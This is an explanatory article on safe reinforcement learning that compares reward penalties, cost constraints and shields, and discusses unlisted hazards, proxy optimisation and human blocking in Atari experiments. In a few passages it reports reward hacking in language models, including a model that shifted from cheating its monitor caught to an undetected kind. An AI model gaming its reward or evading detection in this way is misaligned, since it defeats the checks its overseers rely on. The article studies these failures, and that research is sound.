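# Constrained Reinforcement Learning, Safety Shields and Reward Penalties Against Unforeseen Hazards

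## Three ways to keep a learning agent from harm, and four ways a hazard goes unforeseen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, data centre cooling and medical treatment. Some errors can hurt people, and the subfield of safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent this. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts its methods into three families. Designers can change the reward so that the agent loses points for causing harm, measure harm separately and limit it, or block dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. All three require someone to specify in advance what counts as dangerous, and people overlook hazards or misunderstand the agent's environment.

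A robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with a staircase is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The state, s, is the robot's situation at one moment: where it stands, how fast it is moving, which floor tiles are still dirty. The action, a, is what it does next, such as driving forward, turning or braking. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment, and they cover such things as a wheel slipping on a rug. Each step also yields a number, the reward r(s, a), here one point per tile cleaned. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ (at most 1) once for every step of delay. Since luck enters into it, the agent tries to maximise the expected return:

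J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The agent usually starts without knowing the dynamics, P, and has to find out by acting.

A hazard is a state or action that can cause harm the designers would want to avoid. In this flat, the hazard is the stairs. The current reward has little to do with them. A robot that falls to the bottom can't clean any more tiles upstairs, so it loses some reward, but hardly any if it falls at the end of a run.

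### Penalty, constraint and shield

A reward penalty is the simplest remedy. The designer subtracts a fixed amount, p, whenever a listed bad event occurs:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − p · 1[listed bad event]

The bracket equals one if the event happens and zero otherwise. The designer has to supply the list, a way of detecting each event during training, and the size of p. Choosing p is awkward because it determines how much cleaning offsets a given amount of damage. Suppose the penalty for a fall is 50 points, and a short cut past the stairs gains two tiles per run at a one in a hundred risk of falling. The expected penalty is half a point, so the agent takes the short cut. The penalty also works only while the agent is learning. A robot shipped with a finished policy keeps whatever avoidance it learned, but nothing checks its moves after that. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, even an agent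 acting on its best knowledge may choose an unsafe action.

A constraint keeps harm in a separate account. A cost function, c(s, a), counts listed harms, say one for each fall, and the agent faces a constrained MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_c is the expected total cost, computed like the return but with c in place of r. The designer chooses a limit, d, instead of a penalty weight. Lagrangian training, the usual method, still uses a weight but adjusts it automatically: it maximises r − λc, where the multiplier λ rises when cost exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. This also happens during training, so the cost function is not used after release unless the agent keeps learning.

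The limit applies to an average. Leaving discounting aside, d = 0.01 permits a policy that falls in one run out of a hundred, even if that fall breaks the robot. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, and the strictest require the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability one. But all seven require someone to specify a cost function or a set of unsafe states in advance, so a stricter constraint does not help with a harm that was left out.

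A shield leaves the reward alone and narrows the choice of actions:

a ∈ A_safe(s)

In state s, the agent may take only actions from the permitted set. A shield determines this set from a formal specification ("never enter a stair tile") and a model of how the world responds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning and describes two places to put the shield. It can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after the agent and replace any unsafe action it chooses. In either position, the shield works both during training and in use.

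A shield requires the designer to supply a model of the environment, because it has to act before harm occurs. The model can be coarse, as long as it errs on the side of caution. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down well before anything looks abnormal. The safe set (called the "winning region" in work on shields) contains the states from which, according to the model, the agent can always avoid harm. If the agent ends up outside this set anyway, the shield needs a fallback action, such as stopping immediately.

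Shields are a type of action filter, a component between the agent and the world that checks each proposed action and can override it. Some action filters are learned blockers, which are trained classifiers that mark actions as dangerous but come with no proof of correctness.

### Two faults that look alike

An unforeseen hazard is one that the penalty, cost function, specification or world model in use does not represent correctly. The cause can be a specification gap or a model gap. In a specification gap, nobody listed the hazard as something to avoid, as when a robot vacuum cleaner has no rule about people asleep on the floor. In a model gap, the hazard is listed, but the model of the world is wrong about when it arises, as when the vacuum cleaner has a rule against falling but its map puts the stairs a metre to the left of where they are.

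Only the shield needs an explicit model. An agent trained with a penalty or a constraint often has none, but its policy still contains implicit predictions about which moves end in a fall, and these can be wrong in the same way. Here, "model gap" refers to both cases.

Several publications draw this distinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) separates accidents caused by a wrong objective, which would happen even with perfect learning and infinite data, from accidents where the objective was right but the data or the model was inadequate. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models of the environment, likewise separates hazards missing from the reward, cost or constraint from hazards whose predicted cost is too low. The international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022)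 lists insufficiencies of specification and insufficiencies of performance separately. The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. Correcting a misplaced staircase on a map does not supply a missing rule, nor does adding rules correct the map.

The faults are harder to tell apart after an accident than to define. A broken vase is a stock example in this literature. In Amodei and colleagues, a robot knocks it over because its reward covers only the task, so the fault is a wrong objective. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a robot vacuum that breaks a vase because it never encountered one in training and has not learned that vases are fragile, and classifies the case under robustness. Both descriptions are fair. Whether the vase is a specification gap or a model gap depends on whether breaking things was listed as a hazard,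 which the accident alone doesn't show. Wang and colleagues would trace such a failure to the earliest point at which something went wrong, which takes records of what the system predicted, chose and did.

Sometimes a fault's history provides most of the evidence for how to classify it. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Closed lanes were already a known danger, since an earlier recall, the subject of CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, concerned cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that the company updated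 its software on November 6 to reduce the problem, but that a few days later three more vehicles drove into lanes closed off with cones. This looks like a model gap that persisted after at least one repair. The recall concerned a whole driving system, so it doesn't show how a penalty, a cost function or a shield would have performed.

### Side effects from incomplete knowledge

Household robots provide more everyday examples. For *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) collected examples of negative side effects, which are undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. They drew the examples from news articles and scientific reports and put them in a public repository. In Florida, a robot vacuum ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.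 In South Korea, another sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) reports that the machine kept running while she felt for the power switch, and that it took four firefighters to free her. The hazard to people lying on the floor became apparent only after the product reached Asia.

If its objective is travel time, a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules may still drive through a puddle at full speed and soak people on the pavement, because slowing down would take longer. A gap in a machine's model can also make it too cautious. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move. The objective was fine, but the cars' model didn't include the fact that gulls move when a car edges forward, which the developers later added.

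These anecdotes don show how often such things happen, but they support the paper's account of why the knowledge is missing. Side effects are hard to identify in advance, the place of use differs from the place of training and testing (distribution shift), and people's preferences are hard to encode because they vary between users and cultures. Poor foresight and unrecorded preferences cause specification gaps by leaving the list incomplete. Distribution shift mostly makes the model inaccurate, though a new setting can also introduce a hazard that nobody had reason to list, as the sleeper's floor did.

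Saisubramanian and colleagues describe side effects by seven properties: how severe they are, whether they are reversible, whether the agent can avoid them and still do its task, how frequent they are, whether they are certain or occur only by chance, how much of them the agent can observe, and whether they stop it from finishing the task. The paper notes that an agent may observe the scratch it made on a wall but have no information that scratches are undesirable, so it has no reason to act differently next time. Closing this specification gap requires a signal that marks the scratch as bad, which better cameras would not provide.

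### Four kinds of unforeseen hazard

Whether such a signal exists and when it arrives matter as much as which gap left the hazard unforeseen. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of unforeseen hazard.

One way a hazard goes unforeseen is that a known kind of hazard appears in a new place. Suppose the designers listed falls as a hazard and trained the robot in a flat with stairs beside the kitchen, but its new owner's stairs are behind the sofa. Only the layout has changed. This is normally a model gap, because the map or the trained policy is wrong about where falls happen. But if the designers wrote the rule as "keep off tiles 14 to 17" rather than "never fall", it covers only the original staircase, and the stairs behind the sofa are a specification gap.

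A known kind of hazard can also appear under changed dynamics. For example, the stairs have not moved, but someone has waxed the floor and the robot now needs twice the distance to stop. P has changed but the list has not, so this is purely a model gap. A shield computed for the unwaxed floor would still let the robot brake at the old point. Wang and colleagues note that a close fit to earlier transitions gives no direct evidence about the changed conditions, so a good record on past data doesn't protect against this either.

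Some new kinds of hazard cause harm that affects the reward or the cost after the event. Suppose nobody listed the dog's water bowl as a hazard. The robot tips it over, water gets into the motor, the run ends, and the robot loses the points from the remaining tiles. This is a specification gap, but the harm shows up in the signals the agent learns from. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects that stop the task are relatively easy to identify. The harm can also show up in the cost function if that function counts something general. For example, a sensor that counts every hard knock will count a knock against an object no designer imagined. In either case, the evidence comes only after the harm has happened once. It does not change how a shield with a fixed specification behaves, because the shield does not use reward or cost to decide which actions to permit.

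The last kind is a new hazard that no signal registers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) represents it using small test environments, each with a visible reward and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers really wanted. The paper calls it a specification problem when the two differ and a robustness problem when they match, a division that *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still uses. In one environment, pushing a box into a corner loses the agent ten points on the hidden score but doesn't change its reward. Outside the laboratory, nobody has written down the hidden score, which exists only in what people would have wanted had they thought of the hazard.

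The car in the puddle is an example of a specification gap, and the vacuum cleaner in Florida seems to be another, judging by how it finished its round. More experience will not close these gaps, because the car gets the same good travel time whenever it drives fast through the puddle. The classification depends on the feedback the agent receives. If a wet pedestrian could file a complaint that fed into the cost function, the same splash would become a hazard with a late signal, and the car could learn from the complaint.

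## Why an optimising agent can be drawn towards a hazard nobody listed

Avoiding a hazard often uses time, energy or space that could earn reward instead. When it does, optimisation itself moves the agent towards the hazard. For example, the better a car gets at saving time, the less it will slow down for puddles, even if it soaks people on the pavement. Other unlisted hazards lie where an agent has no particular reason to go, and it meets those only by chance.

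Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this. In their model a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute people care about. People want more of every attribute, so harm shows up as a low value: fewer dry pedestrians, fewer unbroken vases. Their utility, U(s), rises with each one. The attributes compete for resources, however, and a state is feasible only if

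C(s) ≤ 0

where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, bᵢ, below which it can't fall.

The designer can't write down all of U, so the agent gets a proxy, Ũ, which covers only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those. The agent then changes the world bit by bit, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Theorem 1 says that if this process settles at some state s*, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor:

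s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k

The robot vacuum illustrates the proof. Suppose its reward depends only on the number of clean tiles, and it has reached the highest reward it can while still spending some of its battery on moving slowly past the furniture. If it took slightly less care, it would lose no reward and could use the charge it saved to clean a bit more floor, which would raise the reward. This contradicts the assumption that the reward was already at its highest. In symbols, lowering sₖ by a small ε reduces C, which leaves room to raise some listed attribute sⱼ by a small δ, and this increases Ũ. The same argument applies as long as any care remains, so the process can only settle once there is none.

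The agent makes no mistakes here, and people want everything in the proxy. The paper's example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell as optimisation continued. It ended below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy covered.

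### What the theorem needs

An attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome may be optimal, since the omitted attribute might matter so little that giving it up is the right choice. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) shows that whether optimising a proxy lowers true utility can depend on the starting point. Suppose attributes x and y cannot go below zero and share the resource limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Optimising the proxy leads to y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, although a balanced state would give a true utility of about 6.64. True utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts at x = y = 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at x = y = 2.

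A second theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper concerns unlimited losses. It assumes, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Under that assumption, optimising the proxy brings utility below any given level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Neth objects that the floor may not be that low, in which case it limits the damage, as in the example with x and y. Neth also objects that the assumption rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly fail when harm has a limit.

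Neth's replacement condition fits hazards better. Suppose some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Theorem 1 then implies that optimising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than doing nothing would. The second assumption is easy to accept for a grave hazard, since no number of clean tiles makes up for a badly injured person, but it may well be false for a scratch on the wall.

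The theorem also assumes that omitted and listed attributes draw on the same resources, because C must increase with every attribute. If two routes round a table are equally quick and clean equally well, and a vase stands beside one of them, the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer either route. Lowering the omitted attribute frees no resources, so the first step of the proof fails. Sometimes omitted and listed attributes rise together, as with the dog's water bowl. Once the robot has learned what a spill does, the tile reward alone gives it a reason to avoid the bowl.

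The argument also assumes that optimisation runs to completion, but real training stops at some point. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the true reward often rises at first as an agent optimises a proxy, then falls. ("Goodhart's law" is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They treat the gap between proxy and true reward as an angle and, given an upper bound on that angle, derive a stopping point before any true reward within the bound could start to fall. Because this rule guards against the worst case, it may stop training too early and give up some true reward.

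Someone has to supply the bound, though, and a designer who has never thought of a hazard will struggle to estimate how far the reward is from one that includes it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Neth more modestly suggests optimising until things visibly get worse, then stopping to build a better proxy. That could work for a gradual loss, such as a recommender's falling diversity, if someone notices it in time, but not for a hazard that does all its damage at once, because there is no decline to notice before the accident.

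The rise and fall also appears in current systems. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reply to patients in counselling sessions and to write short stories. The reward was a learned score that predicts which texts people prefer. This score kept rising over 200 training steps, but results on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and results on a creative-writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. This is better evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact mechanism of Theorem 1, because the benchmarks are also proxies and a learned score is not a list of attributes.

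An agent that gives some weight to the omitted attributes won't drive them all the way down. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. The agent gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to what its designers really want, so a dimension that the evaluation leaves out keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight. That dimension gets less effort than is ideal, but usually some. The idea goes back to the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

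Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, which is the idea behind impact measures, or people can keep revising the proxy as the world changes. The second remedy needs further assumptions, including that the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Neth points out that both remedies require someone to track attributes that designers often left out because they couldn't measure them.

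### A complete list can still be wrong

A longer list of hazards may not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a proxy with nothing missing can fail. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit lowers the expected value of the world, by human standards, to that of the worst possible state.

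One of their examples is an agent that controls two railway switches, with a train approaching each. People value the four possible settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. If a proxy gives the same values to the first three settings but 1.0 to the crash, an agent that optimises it crashes the trains, even though the proxy is wrong about only one setting. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the designers' test whenever the test allows an error about even one state. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so with 20 switches there are over a million, and a test that tolerates an error rate of one in a million allows the proxy to be wrong about one of them.

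The paper has a less gloomy result for worlds in which people regard some states as perfect. If people in such a world distinguish at least three levels of value, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state. In a continuous world, however, no test of this kind is strict enough. Cross and colleagues slightly change the human value function and add a spike at the worst state. The spike can be so thin that random checks almost never land on it, but it is the highest point, so a sufficiently powerful optimiser will end up there.

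Their last result is closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Here the proxy covers every attribute and rises with each of them, but trades them off at different rates from people. If the set of feasible states is bounded, any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the best state according to some such proxy. This includes whichever of these states people like least. The paper's example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and the satisfaction of the customers. With the wrong trade-off between them, it serves as many meals as it can and lets satisfaction drop to nothing. The robot vacuum that took the short cut past the stairs had a similar fault, because falls were on its list but carried too small a penalty.

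These results are weaker than Theorem 1, though they cover more cases. Theorem 1 applies to every proxy with a gap, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas Cross and colleagues prove only that some bad proxies pass the test. They acknowledge that training would not naturally produce the proxy with the spike, and that they have no estimate of how likely catastrophic proxies are. So adding a missing hazard to the list does help, even though it guarantees nothing. Like Theorem 1, the results assume unlimited optimisation, and Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs that avoid it, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one.

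### Three routes through a flat

In the theorem the agent has no safeguards. With one in place, the agent can end up closer to an unlisted hazard than it would have been without it. Suppose the robot vacuum can clean the flat by one of three routes:

- Route A runs along the top of the stairs and returns 10. The designers listed this hazard, and the cost function records a cost of 1.
- Route B runs past someone asleep on the floor and returns 8. Nobody listed this hazard, so the recorded cost is 0.
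- Route C avoids both and returns 5, also at a recorded cost of 0.

A robot with no safeguard takes route A, which has the highest return. It goes near the stairs on every run and never near the sleeper.

A penalty of 3 for using the stairs route reduces A's reward to 7. B still earns 8 and C still earns 5, so the robot takes B. A shield with a rule against the top of the stairs removes A from the choices, and the robot again takes B because it earns more than C. Both safeguards work as designed, but with either one the robot goes past the sleeper every time.

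A constraint splits the difference. Let the limit on expected cost be 0.5, and let q be the probability that the robot takes A and 1 − q the probability that it takes B. C plays no part, because B returns more at the same recorded cost. The expected return is

10q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + 2q

and the expected cost is q. The robot therefore makes q as large as the limit allows, which is 0.5, and gets an expected return of 9. The multiplier is 2, because each extra unit of permitted cost would add 2 to the return.

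| Safeguard | Route | Expected return, before any penalty | Runs near the stairs | Runs near the sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Penalty of 3 | B | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Shield against the stairs | B | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Constraint with limit 0.5 | A or B, equally often | 9 | 50% | 50% |

Every safeguard increases the robot's exposure to the unlisted hazard. Whether total harm also increases depends on how bad the two hazards are. If a run past the stairs really does 3 points of damage on average, A is worth 7. B is worth 8 minus the damage to the sleeper, so switching from A to B is an improvement only if that damage is below 1. The designers can't make this comparison because nobody has recorded the harm on B.

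No fixed penalty reliably produces the equal mixture of routes that the constraint does. With a penalty of p, route A is worth 10 − p and route B is worth 8, so the robot always takes A if p is below 2 and always takes B if p is above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture of A and B is worth the same, so the penalty doesn't favour the one that meets the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained problem in which no weighted sum of rewards induces the best policy.

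In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) find the same pattern outside reinforcement learning. They minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit between 0 and 1. With a penalty weight below 1, the answer ignores the limit. With a weight above 1, sin x drops to zero, further than the limit requires, and cos x rises to its maximum. At exactly 1, the two extremes tie. They conclude that when a requirement is not negotiable, designers should state it as a constraint instead of searching for the right penalty. This is good advice about the stairs, but it doesn't help the sleeper, whose share of the risk depends on a limit that the designers chose with the stairs in mind.

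The robot takes B whenever the penalty is above 2, whether it is 3 or 3,000. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They penalised a language model solving arithmetic puzzles for the one kind of cheating their monitor could detect. That kind disappeared, but the model's use of another, undetected kind rose from about 1.6% of attempts to about 26%, and the size of the penalty made little difference.

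If the sleeper's room were nearly clean already, so that B returned only 4, none of the safeguards would bring the robot near the sleeper. With the shield, the robot would take C, which returns 5. Under a constraint with a limit of 0.5, it would take A and C equally often, for an average return of 7.5 and a multiplier of 5. A penalty of 3 would have no effect, because A would still be worth 7, but any penalty above 5 would make the robot take C.

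The safeguards can also protect against the unlisted hazard by accident, even though none of them was written to cover it. Suppose the returns are the original ones but the person sleeps at the top of the stairs, so that A carries both hazards and B is harmless. Without a safeguard, the robot passes the sleeper on every run. The penalty of 3 and the shield each reduce this to zero, and the constraint halves it.

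A safeguard's effect on exposure to an unlisted hazard depends on where that hazard lies. The safeguard moves the agent from routes with a recorded cost to the most rewarding route without one, so exposure increases if the unlisted hazard is on the new route but not on the old ones. Theorem 1 gives a reason to worry about this. Where precautions take resources, routes that skip them tend to return more, so the most rewarding route with no recorded cost may well omit a precaution nobody thought to ask for. But if hazards cluster, as they do when the sleeper lies at the top of the stairs, avoiding the listed hazard also avoids the unlisted one.

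## Reward penalties and how far learned avoidance carries over

The robot in the three-routes example already knew what each route was worth. A real agent has to find this out by acting, and a penalty changes its behaviour only by changing what it learns. Many agents keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return they can expect if they take action a in state s and choose well from then on. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects this estimate after every step:

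Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r′(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r′ is the reward after any penalty, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose the robot vacuum is on the tile beside the stairs, and its estimated values are 2 points for driving forward and 1 for turning. It drives forward, falls and loses 50 points. The fall ends the run, so there is no later reward to add. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate for driving forward is 2 + 0.1 × (−50 − 2) = −3.2. This is lower than the estimate for turning, so the robot turns next time. With a penalty of 5, the first fall would lower the estimate only to 1.3, and the robot would have to fall again before turning had the higher estimate.

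The estimate for the tile before that one hardly changes, because it depends on the best action beside the stairs, and turning is still worth 1 point. But if the robot arrives too fast to turn or brake, every action beside the stairs ends in a fall, and after enough falls even the best of them has a negative estimate. The next update then lowers the estimate for speeding on the tile before, and later updates carry the correction back to a tile where the robot could still have slowed down. The robot therefore has to fall more times to learn to brake early than to learn to turn away.

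Researchers call an agent like this model-free, because it has no explicit model of the dynamics. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that without prior knowledge, such an agent won't avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The penalty is in the reward function from the start, but the agent has no information about it before the first fall. If nobody listed the hazard, r′ is the same as r, and the robot learns even from the fall only about the tiles it missed. A model-based agent could do better in principle, since a good model might predict a harm that has never happened. The paper notes that chemists avoid some substances to which nobody has ever been exposed.

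The case for penalties depends on which actions count as similar. Most problems have too many states for a table of estimates, so the agent computes Q with a neural network. Each update then also shifts the estimates for states that the network represents in a similar way, so a fall down one staircase can make the robot less likely to approach another. Designers hope that an agent with enough penalties for known hazards will also avoid hazards that nobody listed, but the penalties first have to work on the known ones.

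### How large a penalty has to be

If a penalty is too small, the agent does better by paying it. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, gives the condition for the simplest case, in which breaking a rule always triggers the penalty. The penalty, p, has to exceed the difference between the best return with a violation and the best return without one:

p > V_violating − V_compliant

In the three-routes example, this difference was 2. The condition identifies the best policy, but training doesn't always find it. When Shen added a penalty after a language-model agent had already learned to break its rules for profit, the violations became less common but did not disappear.

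Often an action only makes harm more likely, and then the penalty has to be larger:

p > extra return ÷ extra probability of harm

For the short cut past the stairs, this comes to 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200, so the penalty of 50 was far too small. To set p correctly, designers would have to know how much each short cut gains and how much risk it adds, which is much of what they wanted the agent to find out.

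Delay also raises the threshold, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that, once it enters an unsafe state, stays there and loses C points on every later step. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps. At best, the agent collects the maximum reward, r_max, until then. A safe action guarantees at least the minimum reward, r_min, for ever. The safe action is worth more if

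C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty C has to be above about 1.9 if harm follows a mistake within 10 steps, but above 193 if it can take 50 steps. Designers who underestimate this delay will therefore set the penalty much too low.

A very large penalty can stop the agent from doing its task. Suppose a cleaning run earns a robot 10 points and carries an unavoidable one in a thousand risk of a fall. If the penalty for a fall is above 10,000 points, the robot will score higher on average by staying in its dock.

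Very large penalties also make learning harder. At a learning rate of 0.1, a single fall with a penalty of 10,000 moves an estimate by about 1,000 points, while everything else the robot is learning is worth a few points. In a neural network, the same update can also lower the estimates for harmless parts of the hall. Some algorithms avoid this by clipping every reward to a narrow range, but clipping also limits the penalty. One agent in Saunders and colleagues' study received only rewards of +1 or −1, so no single penalty could outweigh the points it might collect over a whole game.

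### A penalty computed from the environment

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, show how to calculate a sufficient penalty from two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the largest number of steps that a run can be expected to last, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability, C, measures how much the agent's choices matter. It is the smallest difference that switching from one policy to another makes to the probability of finishing safely, leaving aside switches that make no difference. If single-step rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below

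min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C }

The paper calls this value the Minmax penalty. The reasoning is the same as for the short cut, but it uses worst-case numbers. Over a whole run, one policy can earn at most about (R_max − R_min) × D more than another. A safer policy lowers the probability of harm by at least C. Dividing the largest possible gain by the smallest possible difference in risk gives a penalty that no gain can outweigh.

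The paper's smallest example has a start, a goal two steps away and an unsafe state one step away. The agent loses one point per step. Without an extra penalty, it goes to the unsafe state, because the run then ends one step sooner and the agent loses one point less. With D = 2, C = 1, R_min = −1 and R_max = 0, the formula gives −2, and any penalty below that makes the agent go to the goal instead.

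If actions misfire with probability q, C in this example is 1 − 2q for q below one half. At q = 0.4, C falls to 0.2, which on its own makes the required penalty five times as large. At q = 0.5, the agent's choices no longer affect where it ends up, so no penalty can help.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any penalty harsher than this value, the optimal policy has the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. They also state that any milder penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, which is too strong if taken literally. If an agent loses a point for each step, and the goal is one step away while the lava is three steps away, it goes to the goal even with no penalty for lava. In the paper's example, some milder penalties also produced safe behaviour. The formula therefore gives a penalty that is sufficient but often larger than necessary.

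The agent doesn't know the environment's dynamics, so it can't calculate D and C exactly, and the paper's algorithm estimates the penalty during training instead. The agent records the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with either the lowest reward so far or the lowest value minus the highest, whichever is lower. For example, if the robot vacuum's value estimates have ranged from −1 to 12, the reward for a fall is −13. That fall may reduce the lowest estimate, which increases the penalty for the next one. The algorithm treats C as 1, which is correct only if the environment is deterministic, and relies on these increases to raise the penalty when it is not.

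In a small grid with a patch of lava, penalties that were too mild left the agent unsafe and harsh ones slowed its learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. Nangue Tasse and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot collided far less often than robots trained with two constraint methods whose cost limit was zero, but it also earned less reward. The task suited the method, because the researchers had changed it so that every collision ended the run, and their theory covers only hazards that end the run. The theory also treats all hazards as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts as much as hitting a baby.

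ROSARL makes it much easier to choose the size of a penalty, but it doesn't help decide which states to penalize. The algorithm checks whether each new state is unsafe, and someone has to specify which states count. The state with the person asleep on the floor isn't marked as unsafe, so the robot receives no penalty.

### Penalties and blocking on three Atari games

An agent can keep causing a harm it is penalized for, even when the penalty exceeds anything it could gain. Saunders and colleagues found this in a 2017 experiment on three Atari games. They defined one catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without any safeguard, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

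For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched a slowed-down game, blocked each catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked attempt. The researchers then trained a classifier on the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. They set its threshold low to reduce the chance of missing a catastrophic action, accepting that it would block some harmless ones.

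A comparison agent had the same human protection at the start, but afterwards its only safeguard was a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, this penalty was larger than the best total score any agent achieved, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without a safeguard, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

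To find out why, the researchers measured how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game. They tested it with learning on and off. They also compared an agent that sampled actions from its policy with one that always took the most probable action.

| Learning rate | How the agent chose actions | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | At random from its policy | 0.012 |
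| 0.0001 | Always the most probable | 0.079 |
| 0 | At random from its policy | 0.003 |
| 0 | Always the most probable | 0 |

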